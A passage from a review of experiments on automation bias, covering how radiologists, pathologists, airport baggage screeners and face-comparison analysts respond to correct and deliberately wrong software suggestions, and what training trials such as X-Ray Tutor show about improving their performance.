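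| Kim and colleagues: the same spots, with marks | 23.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

The three groups in the mammography experiment did almost equally well when the advice was right, and differed clearly only when it was wrong. A department that tested its staff only on cases the software gets right would therefore not notice who was relying on it. However, the drop of about 60 percentage points for inexperienced readers overstates the harm. The radiologists read nothing without suggestions, so nobody knows how many of the 12 mammograms they would have got wrong anyway. The measure is also strict, because it counts a category that is one step off as an error even if it would not have changed the patient's care.

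Experience seems to help most against false alarms. Inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high. In the aneurysm experiment, false marks had no visible effect on the ratings of the three most senior readers. But the readers in the British experiment who lost 32 points on cancers the software did not mark were also experienced.

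It is not clear what protects the senior readers. Of the ten false alarms in the aneurysm experiment, five were loops in a blood vessel, three were funnel-shaped openings of a branch and two were small perforating arteries. A neuroradiologist has seen hundreds of these, while a resident with six months in the specialty may not know that they can look like an aneurysm. If this knowledge is what protects senior readers, instructors could teach the short list of lookalikes directly.

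*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment, with 140 radiologists and 15 chest X-ray tasks. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict how much AI assistance affected a radiologist's performance. This need not contradict the smaller studies. The trainees in the aneurysm experiment gained the most from right advice and lost the most from wrong advice, and the two effects could partly cancel on an ordinary mix of cases. Still, results from a group of three readers are weak evidence about other readers, and the larger study is a reason not to decide who needs training by seniority alone.

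Dratsch's team and Kim's team both introduced the software with only correct examples. Kim and colleagues showed each reader five correct findings, partly to build trust in the program. A product demonstration can easily do the same, unlike an onboarding session that includes typical failures. Neither experiment had a group with a different introduction, so the results don't show how many of the errors the introduction caused.

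### Heatmaps, explanations and persuasive reasons

Many developers hope that readers will catch more errors if the software shows what it based its output on. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the most encouraging result, from a team led by Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms in three rounds at least a month apart: unaided, with a program's suggested category, and with both the category and a heatmap. The heatmap was a coloured overlay of the areas that most influenced the program's output. The researchers had moved 30% of the suggestions by one category without telling the readers.

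When readers saw a wrong suggestion before making their own decision, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). With heatmaps, they followed it in 32 (17.8%). The two least experienced readers improved the most, from 25 of 60 readings (41.7%) to 12 (20.0%). The two most experienced readers followed 30.0% of wrong suggestions without heatmaps and still followed about one in six with them.

The heatmaps may not account for all of this. They came in the last round, when the readers were seeing the mammograms for the third time and had already worked with the suggestions once. Also, if the heatmaps still reflected the program's original analysis, an unremarkable heatmap next to an alarming category would have revealed the alteration. When a program makes its own mistake, however, the heatmap comes from the same faulty calculation and may support the error.

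AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a larger study, led by Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan, in which explanations helped much less. Clinicians from hospitals in 13 US states judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing failure, using the history, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. Their accuracy was 73% unaided and 75.9% with an ordinary program. It fell to 61.7% with a program that the researchers had made systematically biased. Adding explanations to the biased program's output raised accuracy only to 63.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

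Not all of these clinicians specialized in reading images, and two-thirds did not know that such programs could be biased against particular groups of patients. An explanation that points to the wrong part of an X-ray helps only a reader who can recognize the error. The clinicians lost 11.3 points with the biased program, about four times the 2.9 points they gained with the ordinary one. At those rates, the benefit would disappear if the software behaved like the biased version on about one case in five.

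The chest X-ray experiment with made-up software results tested a simpler approach, drawing a box around the suspicious area whenever the software said "abnormal". With boxes, readers missed 20.7% of the cancers that the software had called normal, compared with 33.0% without them. This improvement is surprising because those images never had a box. The researchers suggest that the boxes saved readers effort on other images, leaving more attention for these. But the difference was only two or three readings out of 20, and the condition with boxes always came last. The boxes did not significantly reduce the errors that false alarms caused.

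Software can now also explain its advice in sentences. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which a team led by Jiyoung Song of Seoul National University Hospital had 10 readers diagnose 100 chest cases with suggestions from large language models, which are programs that generate text. One model worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right 76% of the time. An older one looked at the images themselves and was right 27% of the time. Well-argued reasons made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion, but also raised the odds that they would accept a wrong one by a factor of 1.71. In one case, a model argued fluently for the wrong kind of chest tumour, and four of five readers accepted its suggestion. Greater expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion.

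An explanation can be persuasive without being good, so readers need to check its reasons against the image. For example, a radiologist can look at the image to confirm or refute a claim such as "strong enhancement next to the pleura". Judging whether that finding makes the proposed diagnosis more likely than the alternatives is a separate step that requires medical knowledge.

Draft reports raise the same problem on a larger scale, because the radiologist edits a finished text. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, cites a large study in which reviewers found 70.5% of machine-written chest X-ray reports acceptable, compared with 73.3% of those by radiologists. They judged that 18.5% of the machine's reports and 17.8% of the radiologists' missed something. These ratings compare the quality of the texts, but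 they don't measure whether a radiologist who starts from a draft that omits a tumour will notice the omission. Only an experiment with planted errors could measure that. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of clinical reasoning with AI, considers it plausible that fluent text worsens automation bias but found no study that tested this directly.

According to RSNA, the North American radiology society, Dratsch suggested reducing the bias by showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. His experiment tested none of these. In software that scores only the regions it marks, showing probabilities would not help with a cancer below the threshold, because it would have no number beside it.

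### Reading alone first, and reading in a hurry

Pesapane's team tested whether readers are less swayed by wrong suggestions if they decide first and see the software's output afterwards. When readers saw a wrong suggestion only after their first reading, they abandoned a correct answer for it in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%), hardly fewer than the 65 in which they followed a suggestion they had seen from the start. These figures give little reason to expect that an initial unaided reading prevents errors by itself. The researchers still recommend one, along with a written record of it. The record would let an auditor see what the software changed, and the reading gives the radiologist unaided practice.

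A change of mind is not always a sign of bias. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports the reasons residents gave for revising a reading after seeing the software's output. When they changed the category, some said the software had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and about as many said they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the software. A resident who becomes more confident without seeing anything new in the image has no new evidence about the patient beyond the software's output.

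In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. This estimate matters because some genetic tests are unreliable on samples with too few tumour cells. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with a real program, which was accurate on about half of the images and made sizeable errors on the rest. In each round, they worked under time pressure on half of the images, with ten seconds for each.

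The program reduced the average error of their estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 readings with the program, experts moved their estimate to the other side of 25% to agree with it. These changes could alter a patient's care, and although the average error fell, more of them were wrong (38) than right (29).

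Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 harmful changes as a 7% rate of automation bias. They divide by all readings, including those in which the program was right or the expert was already wrong. The rate must be higher among readings in which the expert was initially right and the program was wrong, because only those could produce a harmful change.

Time pressure made harmful changes larger but no more frequent. There were 19 in each condition, and the final estimates in these cases were off by 27.8 percentage points under the time limit and 19.4 without it. Across all images, the experts moved 54% of the way towards the program's estimate under the time limit and 48% without it, on the researchers' measure. More experienced participants moved less, but the measure does not separate good advice from bad, so part of that difference may come from ignoring useful advice.

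### Correct advice that readers ignore

Readers also reject correct advice. The pathology experts seldom changed their answer when the program contradicted it, and Rosbach and colleagues note that this reluctance did not depend on whether the program was right. Brady and colleagues call rejecting a program's advice algorithmic aversion. It gets less attention than automation bias, perhaps because an expert who overrules a program looks diligent even when the program is right.

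In an experiment with professional radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that the software's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient that the software lacked did. According to their paper, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, the predictions did not help because the radiologists gave them too little weight and treated them as independent of their own observations.

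A radiologist and the software may both suspect pneumonia because of the same faint shadow on a chest X-ray. The radiologist may feel that two observers have confirmed the finding, but if the shadow is only a fold of skin, both are wrong for the same reason. Their agreement should therefore raise the radiologist's confidence less than a second, independent test would. Radiologists who overlook this can become too certain when the software agrees with them, even while a general distrust of the software leads them to ignore it when it disagrees.

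Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of that study, told Radiology Today that radiologists sometimes defer too much to software and sometimes discount valid findings. Clinicians need to know which mistake they tend to make, and on which kinds of case. They could find out by keeping a record of their disagreements with the software and checking it against the final diagnoses.

Agarwal and colleagues argue, more radically, that unless radiologists' mistakes in combining evidence can be corrected, it is usually best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the software, and rarely to both together. Rajpurkar and the physician Eric Topol argued for a similar separation of roles in an editorial that RSNA (2025) summarises. Radiologists would then not have to weigh the software's advice, but nobody would catch its errors in the cases it handled alone, and the people dividing up the work would have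 to know in advance which cases to give it. Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion also depends on the mistakes remaining uncorrected, and their experiment measured how radiologists use predictions now without trying to teach them a better way.

### What differs in daily work

In these experiments, the software is wrong far more often than a hospital would accept. Its suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 mammograms in Dratsch's experiment and for 28 of the 60 in Taib's. It is unclear which way this distorts the results. Readers who encounter many errors may grow wary and catch more of them than they would at work. Paola Clauser, a radiologist whose editorial on the British experiment is quoted by Hall, expects that readers used to good software might overlook a change in its performance after an update. But Taib's readers had used such software very little, and some of their errors might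 disappear with practice.

The experimental setting may also have made participants more or less careful than they are at work. Kim and colleagues told their readers to look for aneurysms, which probably made them more thorough than on a busy day. In an earlier report on the pathology experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) suspect that their participants, who had no clinical background on the patients, took less care than usual. They also point out that pressure in a real laboratory comes from the number of samples waiting, not from a countdown. The findings may not carry over to every kind of imaging. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound staff, notes that no comparable experiment has given them wrong suggestions during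 a live scan, where the image depends on how the operator moves the probe.

No patient was harmed by a wrong answer in any of these studies, and no reader could be sued for one. To imitate a little of that pressure in the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists were told in one condition that the software's results would stay in the patient's file and in another that they would be deleted. They went along with false alarms 86.0% of the time when the results were to be kept and 80.5% when they were to be deleted. The difference is small, but real liability should also make readers more likely to go along with false alarms. Two radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said they would feel compelled to follow up an alarm for legal reasons even if they doubted that there was an aneurysm. Better image reading would not change that decision, because they had already read the image correctly.

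## Experiments in baggage screening, face comparison and aircraft identification

An airport explosives detector responds only to material that could be an explosive, but the screener must also find guns and knives. An alarm can therefore draw attention to one part of a bag while a different kind of threat is elsewhere in it. Experiments with screeners have tested how much this matters. In experiments on faces and aircraft, by contrast, the operator usually knows where to look and has to decide what the image shows.

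### Alarms in the wrong place

In their 2025 experiment, Huegli and colleagues studied miscues with professional screeners from one international airport. They tested 112 people and analysed 99, excluding those with unusually low detection rates or incomplete data. Each screener judged 534 X-ray images of cabin bags, of which 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. A simulated detector put a red frame around 48 of the bombs and raised 32 wrong alarms. The wrong alarms all fell on harmless bags for one group of screeners, all on bags with a gun or knife outside the frame for a second group, and equally on both for a third.

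Screeners who saw miscues found about 8 percentage points fewer knives than those who saw only ordinary false alarms. The results for guns, which are larger and vary less in shape, were less clear. The group with only miscues found about as many guns as the group with only false alarms, but the group with both found fewer. All three groups found 90–93% of the bombs.

Huegli and colleagues had prepared the screeners for these errors by telling them the detector's hit rate and false alarm rate and explaining that a red frame could mean a bomb, a harmless bag, or a harmless object in a bag with a gun or knife elsewhere. The screeners then judged 66 practice images and learned after each one whether they had been right. A short onboarding session at an airport might include little more. The practice set contained only four guns and four knives, so nobody can have practised on more than eight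 miscues. Every group received the preparation, so the study cannot rule out that it prevented some errors. Huegli and colleagues leave open whether specific training in judging alarms would reduce the problem.

The 8-point loss is an average over all the knife images, most of which had no misplaced alarm. In the group with only miscues, half of the knife images had one. If all the additional misses occurred on those images, a misplaced alarm lowered the chance of finding the knife by about 16 points. In the mixed group, only a quarter of the knife images had one, so the loss would be about 32 points. At a checkpoint, a detector with a false alarm rate of 7% would put a misplaced alarm on about seven of every 100 bags with a knife, and losses of 16 to 32 points on those bags would mean one or two more missed knives per 100. Targets are rarer at work than in the experiment, so Huegli and colleagues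 expect miscues to do more harm there.

They also suggest why the mixed group may have had more trouble. In the group with only miscues, a wrong alarm always meant that the bag contained something else, so screeners could learn to continue searching. In the mixed group, the bag might also be harmless. At a real checkpoint, however, almost every bag with a wrong alarm is harmless, so a screener who dismisses an alarm and stops searching will nearly always be right and will seldom learn about the exceptions.

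The screeners may have stopped searching early. In studies of visual search, people who find one target often miss a second, especially if it looks different, and a convincing false alarm may have a similar effect. But this explanation is uncertain, because response times did not differ significantly between the groups and nobody recorded where the screeners looked. A questionnaire about trust would not have revealed the problem, because all three groups rated their trust in the detector at about 3 on a scale from 1 to 7.

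### Bombs inside electronics

The same research group had got much worse results with bombs in an earlier experiment. In 2022, Huegli and colleagues built bombs, guns and knives into laptops and everyday electrical objects, such as kettles and conference speakerphones. They wanted to know whether passengers could leave electronics in their bags, which speeds up the queue. They analysed data from 98 screeners in three groups. Two groups saw the devices in separate trays, one with a detector and one without. The third had a detector and saw the devices inside packed bags. The detector flagged 12 of the 16 bombs and raised 34 false alarms.

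| Result with the detector | Devices in trays | Devices left in bags |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms that screeners dismissed | 42% | 54% |
| Unflagged bombs that screeners missed | 60% | 82% |
| False alarms that screeners dismissed | 87% | 92% |
| All bombs found, worked out from the rows above | about 54% | about 39% |

A screener who only followed the detector's alarms would have found 75% of the bombs. The group with the detector still found more bombs than the group without it when devices were in trays, but not when devices were left in bags.

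Huegli and colleagues attribute the missed unflagged bombs to screeners relying too much on the detector. That may be right, but the experiment had no comparison group that searched packed bags without a detector. Each screener also saw only four unflagged bombs, and the result depends heavily on how hard those images were.

The screeners in the 2025 experiment, by contrast, found more bombs than the detector did. Even if all the bombs they missed were among the 16 that raised no alarm, they still found about 60% of those 16, compared with 18% for devices left in bags.

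Task difficulty can explain much of this difference. A complete bomb has a power source, a trigger, a detonator and an explosive charge, usually connected by wires, and trained screeners can recognise these parts. Inside a notebook computer, the parts lie among other wires, batteries and circuit boards. Screeners who can't recognise the bomb have only the detector's record to go by, and most alarms are false while most unflagged bags are safe. They therefore dismiss true alarms and also pass bombs that the detector missed. This explanation also fits the finding that a misplaced alarm impaired the search for knives more than the search for guns, which are easier to see.

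The two experiments also differed in alarm accuracy and screener experience. In 2025, 60% of the alarms were right, compared with 26% in 2022. Nearly half of the screeners in 2022 had less than a year of experience. Either difference could have made the 2022 screeners dismiss more alarms.

A further experiment by the group is more informative because the same screeners searched for easy and hard targets. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021) describes screeners looking for complete bombs and for bare explosives, which lack a bomb's other parts and often look like harmless organic material. With a detector that had a hit rate of 86% and a false alarm rate of 20%, they ignored about half of the true alarms on bare explosives. They did not have this problem with complete bombs, and found 79–88% of them with each of three detectors. Because the screeners and detectors were the same for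 both types of target, the difference must be due mostly to the targets.

The experiment also confirmed that screeners' compliance depends on how often the alarms are right. When about 30% of alarms were right, screeners treated 28% or 32% of them as real, depending on the detector. When 50% were right, they treated 48% as real. Psychologists call this probability matching. It is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell true alarms from false ones, because they will dismiss both about equally often. The screeners complied more with true alarms than with false ones, but their hit rate was still lower than the detector's.

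This implies that the benefit of image practice depends on the target. Screeners can learn to recognise a detonator, which should help them judge alarms on complete bombs. They have much less to learn about a block of explosive that looks like cheese, and more practice may leave them almost as dependent on the detector as before.

### Experience and the form of the help

Less experienced screeners tend to gain more from a detector. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) compared screeners at two international airports. Experienced screeners were already good at finding complete bombs, and the detector helped them only with bare explosives. Screeners with less than a year in the job improved substantially at finding both. Staff at the two airports also differed in their familiarity with automation, so experience may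 not fully explain the difference in improvement.

Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, compared 30 certified screeners with 31 students who had never done the work. Participants searched for guns and knives in grey images. Half of each group had an aid that they could switch off, set to indicate only that the bag contained a target, or set to draw a frame around the suspected object. The aid never missed a target, though it sometimes framed the wrong object or raised an alarm on a harmless bag.

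The aid helped students far more than it helped screeners. Students located 42% of the targets without it and 57% with it, while screeners improved only from 74% to 78%, a difference that could be due to chance. With the aid, screeners were more willing to report a target but no better at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones. Their average scores convert to a hit rate of roughly 76% and a false alarm rate of 6% without the aid, and about 84% and 9% with it. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed weapon is compared with a needless search.

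Screeners also complied with 76% of alarms, compared with 58% for students. They see more guns without help, so they would agree with more true alarms even if they were no more inclined to obey the aid. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that experts used the aid to confirm their own judgement and novices used it as a guide, but they did not ask participants how they used it. Three of the 15 screeners who could use the aid chose to work without it throughout.

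The best alarm format may depend on how accurate the software is. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, students worked with software that they knew was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. When the software signalled only "danger" or "safe", students performed better with more accurate software. When it used four graded signals, including "warning" and "possible-safe", they performed worst with the 90% software, and distinguished dangerous bags from harmless ones less well than that software did alone. Perhaps they took a "warning" or "possible-safe" signal as a reason to overrule the software, even though it was accurate.

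This finding needs replication, because only six people worked at each level of accuracy. The researcher also excluded a participant for being less accurate than the software, on the grounds that he had probably misunderstood the instructions. But such an experiment should detect operators who make good software worse, and excluding one may have made the teams' overall results look better than they were.

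Better images can help screeners more directly than better alarms. Hold baggage, which passengers check in, first goes through an automatic explosives detector, and screeners inspect only the bags it flags. In *Detecting bombs in hold baggage*, Latscha, Merks and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 51 professional screeners to a display that showed each bag from two fixed angles or one that let them rotate the image and view it layer by layer, like a medical CT scan. Both displays had the same image quality, and half of the 256 bags contained a bomb.

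Screeners found more bombs with the 3D display, and their false alarm rate did not rise significantly. According to CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 35* (2026), the gain was most valuable for cluttered bags, and screeners spent the additional time mainly on cluttered bags without a bomb. None of the screeners had used 3D images at work before, and they had only a short introduction, so the advantage did not depend on a long course. An earlier comparison, *Detecting Bombs in X-Ray Images of Hold Baggage*, likewise found that skill learned with one type of image seems to transfer to the other.

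Screeners may still need instruction in using the new controls. *Airport security X-ray screening of hold baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Merks and Schwaninger, 2018) suggests that a protocol for judging alarms on screen could further improve detection with 3D images. Such a protocol gives the screener a fixed way to examine an alarmed area. It might also address miscues if its last step were to search the rest of the bag.

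### A second search for every alarm

Based on their experiments, Huegli and colleagues recommend that every bag with an explosives alarm go to a second search, whatever the screener thinks of the alarm. This is a more radical change than training screeners better. In the second search, another officer tests the bag for traces of explosives, searches it by hand, or does both. The airport can require screeners to send these bags on or have the equipment divert them automatically. Hättenschwiler and colleagues found that automatic diversion detected more explosives than leaving the decision to screeners, but also produced slightly more false alarms.

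The figures from 2022 allow a rough estimate of that drawback for 10,000 bags containing electronics, 10 of which also contain a bomb. The estimate assumes that screeners behave as they did in the experiment and that a second search finds every bomb in the bags sent to it.

| Who decides about alarmed bags | Bombs found, out of 10 | Harmless bags searched again |
|---|---|---|
| The screener | about 4 | about 350 |
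| Nobody: every alarmed bag is searched again | about 8 | about 1,170 |

The rule doubles the number of bombs found and more than triples the number of needless searches. Whether an airport can manage the extra searches depends mainly on the detector's false alarm rate. According to CASRA, second searches of about 5% of bags seem feasible without more staff, but 20% would be impractical. Older detectors have false alarm rates near 20%, so airports that use them must choose between finding fewer bombs and searching an impractical number of bags. Airports and manufacturers say newer detectors based on CT scanning may bring the rate below 5%.

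CASRA recommends the rule whenever fewer than half of the alarms are right. Real checkpoints practically always meet that condition. If one bag in 1,000 contained a bomb and the detector caught 75% of the bombs, fewer than half of its alarms would be right once it raised more than one false alarm per 1,300 or so harmless bags.

A second search doesn't help find bombs that trigger no alarm, and Huegli and colleagues still want screeners to inspect every image for bombs, guns and knives. It also solves the problem of miscues only if the second officer looks for more than explosives. Wiping a harmless jar for traces would clear the alarm without finding the knife in the same bag. The second officer, like the screener, will also see many false alarms in a row. This should affect a chemical test less than a quick look at an image, but it may also affect a hand search.

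### Faces chosen because they look alike

Baggage screeners look for objects they have studied, but analysts who compare faces usually work with two photographs of people they have never met. Age, lighting and camera angle can make photographs of the same person look very different, and photographs of two different people can look very similar.

Face recognition software makes the comparison harder because it selects candidates by their resemblance to the wanted person. If it returns the top 20 from a database of a million photographs, each candidate looks more like the wanted person, by the software's measure, than 99.998% of the database does. A larger database is likely to contain closer lookalikes. If the wanted person is not in the database, every candidate on the list is a lookalike.

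Long lists add to the risk. Suppose an analyst checks a list of 20 lookalikes, with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each one, and the judgements are independent. The chance of accepting at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real judgements are not independent, since an analyst who compares all 20 faces will often reject the weaker candidates once a better one appears. But an error rate that seems acceptable for a single pair can still be too high for a list.

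White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on lists of photographs that a real face recognition system had selected from a large passport database. Passport offices use such lists to find applicants who already hold a passport under another name. In the first experiment, participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adults and more than 60% of those for children.

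The second experiment compared students with passport officers who used the system in their daily work, and the two groups did equally well. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training and experience, outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points. If the students and passport officers were wrong about half the time, as in the first experiment, the specialists were wrong on about three lists in ten.

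The officers' result suggests that experience on the job may not be enough to teach this skill. They had seen many candidate lists, but an officer who overlooks a fraudulent applicant seldom finds out. The specialists' advantage may come from their training, from the feedback of experienced colleagues, or from the kind of person who takes up and stays in that job. Comparing existing groups can't separate these explanations, but trials of training courses and of selecting gifted staff can help.

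### When the software states a match

Some systems give the operator a verdict on a single pair of faces. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Some saw a label stating that a person or a computer had judged the pair to be the same or different, and others saw no label.

The labels moved the ratings by a full step on the response scale. The effect was the same whether the labels were attributed to a person or a computer, even though the volunteers trusted human identification less. Yet the volunteers distinguished matching from non-matching pairs equally well with and without labels. Apparently they still looked at the faces but changed how much resemblance they required before calling two faces a match.

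Operators should let the software's verdict influence them to some extent, since it is evidence too. But this becomes dangerous when someone later treats the operator's answer as independent confirmation. A police officer might believe that both the software and an analyst identified the suspect, when the software's verdict had already shifted the analyst's. As in radiology, a written record of the analyst's judgement before seeing the verdict would show what the verdict changed.

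Operators can also lose some of the benefit of accurate software by overruling it. In *Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2023) reported five experiments in which people judged pairs of faces with help from a simulated system that was right more than 90% of the time, based on the performance of a real one. People were more accurate with the system than alone, but less accurate than the system by itself, because they overruled many of its correct decisions and failed to correct many of its errors.

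In one version, the researchers made the system err only on pairs that people found easy, with more than 89% of unaided answers correct. Participants still often failed to correct the errors, even though these conditions should be ideal for human oversight.

These participants did not know which pairs the system would get wrong. The experiments therefore show that oversight fails when people have to guess when to intervene, but not whether teaching them the system's typical errors beforehand would help.

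*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams performing one-to-one face matching tasks* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) reports a follow-up in which 160 people used a simulated system that was 95% accurate. People who trusted automation more gained more from its help. Average accuracy was still below 95%, though a few participants scored 100%. Encouraging trust would presumably reduce accuracy with a poor system, so the result does not support teaching trust in general. It does suggest that people differ in how well they use the same software, which an employer could measure before assigning them to the task.

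### Friendly or hostile aircraft

The experiments on baggage and faces provide little evidence about what operators need to know about AI in general. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) addressed this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, which reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. They could change their answer after seeing a suggestion attributed to either an AI system or a human analyst.

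Participants with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Participants' willingness to change their answer also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the researchers said the adviser was.

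Horowitz and Kahn measured what participants already knew about AI and did not teach them anything, so their results don't show whether a brief introduction to AI could move operators in training from mild distrust to excessive trust. People with a little knowledge of AI may differ from the rest in age, education or confidence, and those differences could produce the curve. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake. Military analysts have learned to recognise aircraft, and the evidence from screeners suggests that people who can do the task themselves use advice differently from people who can't.

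### What each task asks of the operator

A baggage screener can miss a knife by never looking at it, or by looking at it and not recognising it. Training has to cover both search and recognition, and the evidence on miscues suggests that it should include continuing the search after dismissing an alarm. Much of the recognition skill can be taught because guns, detonators and wires recur from bag to bag, and computer-based practice already teaches screeners to recognise them.

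Face comparison involves almost no search, and the analyst can't memorise the targets because each case concerns new people. The analyst can still carry over a method of comparing features and a willingness to reject every face on a list. The passport officers' performance suggests that people don't acquire either through repetition without reliable feedback.

Aircraft identification, at least in the simple form that Horowitz and Kahn tested, lies between baggage screening and face comparison. The picture already shows the object, as in face comparison, but the types of aircraft form a limited set that a person could study, like prohibited articles in baggage. An operator who learned them well would need to guess less about how far to trust the adviser. In all three tasks, being able to check the software's answer is far more useful than knowing its overall accuracy, though this ability is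 much harder to acquire with faces.

### Frequent targets and quiet rooms

In almost every experiment, participants see far more targets than they would at work. The table gives the figures for the baggage experiments. The alarms in those experiments were also right much more often than they would be at a checkpoint.

| Experiment | People analysed | Images with a target | Alarms that were right |
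|---|---|---|---|
| Huegli and colleagues, 2025 | 99 screeners | 24% | 60% |
| Huegli and colleagues, 2022 | 98 screeners | 12.5% | 26% |
| Chavaillaz and colleagues | 30 screeners, 30 students | 50% | about 75% |
| Latscha and colleagues | 51 screeners | 50% | 50% |
| *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* | 18 students | 30% | 50–79% |

Researchers use frequent targets because, with one bomb in 1,000 bags, a screener would have to judge 64,000 images to see as many bombs as in the 2025 experiment. But people need less evidence to report a target when targets are common, so both hit rates and false alarm rates are probably higher in these experiments than at work.

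Comparisons between groups may carry over better. According to research that Chavaillaz and colleagues cite, how often targets appear has little effect on how well people can tell dangerous bags from harmless ones. If so, 3D images should keep their advantage at a real airport, even if the hit rate with either display is lower. Findings about compliance are less safe to extend. Screeners matched their responses to alarms that were right 30% or 50% of the time, but nobody in these experiments worked for months with alarms that were right only 1% of the time, as at the imagined checkpoint. Experienced screeners might dismiss nearly all of those alarms, or they might send more bags to a second search because a missed bomb would be catastrophic.

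The setting also differed, because screeners in the 2025 experiment worked in a quiet room before their shift, in sessions of about 90 minutes including the instructions and a break. They had no queue of passengers and no supervisor questioning how many bags they sent for a second search. Adrian Schwaninger, who chairs CASRA, co-authored all the airport experiments in the table, and CASRA sells the training simulator used in several of them, which raises a question about their independence. This is no reason to reject the findings, some of which favour automatic decisions over better-trained screeners, but few other groups have tested professional screeners with realistic images.

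Rare targets are also a problem in face comparison. Most passport applicants are honest, so an officer who reviews candidate lists will usually be right to reject every face. An experiment with many fraudulent applicants keeps participants alert to fraud, but in a passport office, months of correct rejections could make officers quicker to reject the next list, even when it contains the applicant's other identity. Police work can create the opposite pressure, since an investigator who runs a search hopes to find someone and may be more willing to accept a lookalike.

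## Trials that test training itself

An airport that says it has trained its screeners to work with a new detector may have given them more practice at reading X-rays, taught them where the detector succeeds and fails, let them experience a failure during practice, or sent them on a general course about AI. The claim in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training cannot prevent automation bias covers all four kinds of training, but researchers have mostly tested them separately.

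An employer needs to know whether a course raises operators' average score by the time it ends. The employer also needs to know whether operators do well months later on images the course did not contain, and whether they still follow the software when it is right.

### Practice at reading images

The largest studies concern X-Ray Tutor, a computer program for practising baggage screening. It shows an X-ray image of a bag for 15 seconds, and the trainee either clicks on a prohibited item or passes the bag. The program then gives the right answer, makes any prohibited item flicker and offers information about it. Trainees begin with items in positions that are easy to recognise. As each person improves, the program rotates the items, covers them with other objects and puts them in fuller bags. A 20-minute session contains 150 to 300 images.

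At two medium-sized European airports, researchers compared 181 screeners who used X-Ray Tutor with 191 who used one of two conventional programs, which had smaller image libraries and did not adapt to the trainee. Both groups practised for about 20 minutes a week and took the same test at the start, after three months and after six months. In the test, they judged 256 images of bags, half of which contained a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item.

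After three months, the X-Ray Tutor group at each airport was ahead of the comparison group by slightly more than one standard deviation, so its average member did better than about 85% of that group. The researchers withheld the detection rates for security reasons. One of the conventional programs had no measurable effect despite requiring 20 minutes of practice a week, and the other had a small effect.

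The gains also depended on the target. Bombs were the hardest items to detect at first, but after six months the X-Ray Tutor groups found them as well as they found guns. The bombs were all complete devices, so the result doesn't apply to bare explosives. The groups improved least at finding knives, probably because knives are small and have few distinctive features. Screeners' tendency to miss targets when alarms pointed to the wrong place was also clearest for knives, so practice helps least with a target that software can make harder to find.

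To test whether the skill carried over to new articles, the researchers put only half of the test's prohibited articles in the training library. After three months, screeners at the first airport had improved by 1.19 standard deviations on the practised articles and 0.92 on the new ones. At the second airport, the figures were 1.77 and 1.24. Between 70% and 77% of the gain therefore carried over. But each new article resembled a practised one, and other researchers have found a large drop in performance when they replaced practised targets with new ones from the same category. The training might therefore help screeners much less with a bomb built in an unfamiliar way.

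A study of 5,717 screeners, funded by the Canadian Air Transport Security Authority, covered four years of practice with X-Ray Tutor. Screeners who had practised more did better on an annual test, and individuals improved as their practice accumulated. Keen screeners may practise more, which would exaggerate the difference between screeners, and anybody may improve after a year on the job, which would exaggerate the individual gains. Still, together with the results from the two airports, this is good evidence that regular practice works for as long as it continues. It doesn't show how quickly the skill fades when practice stops.

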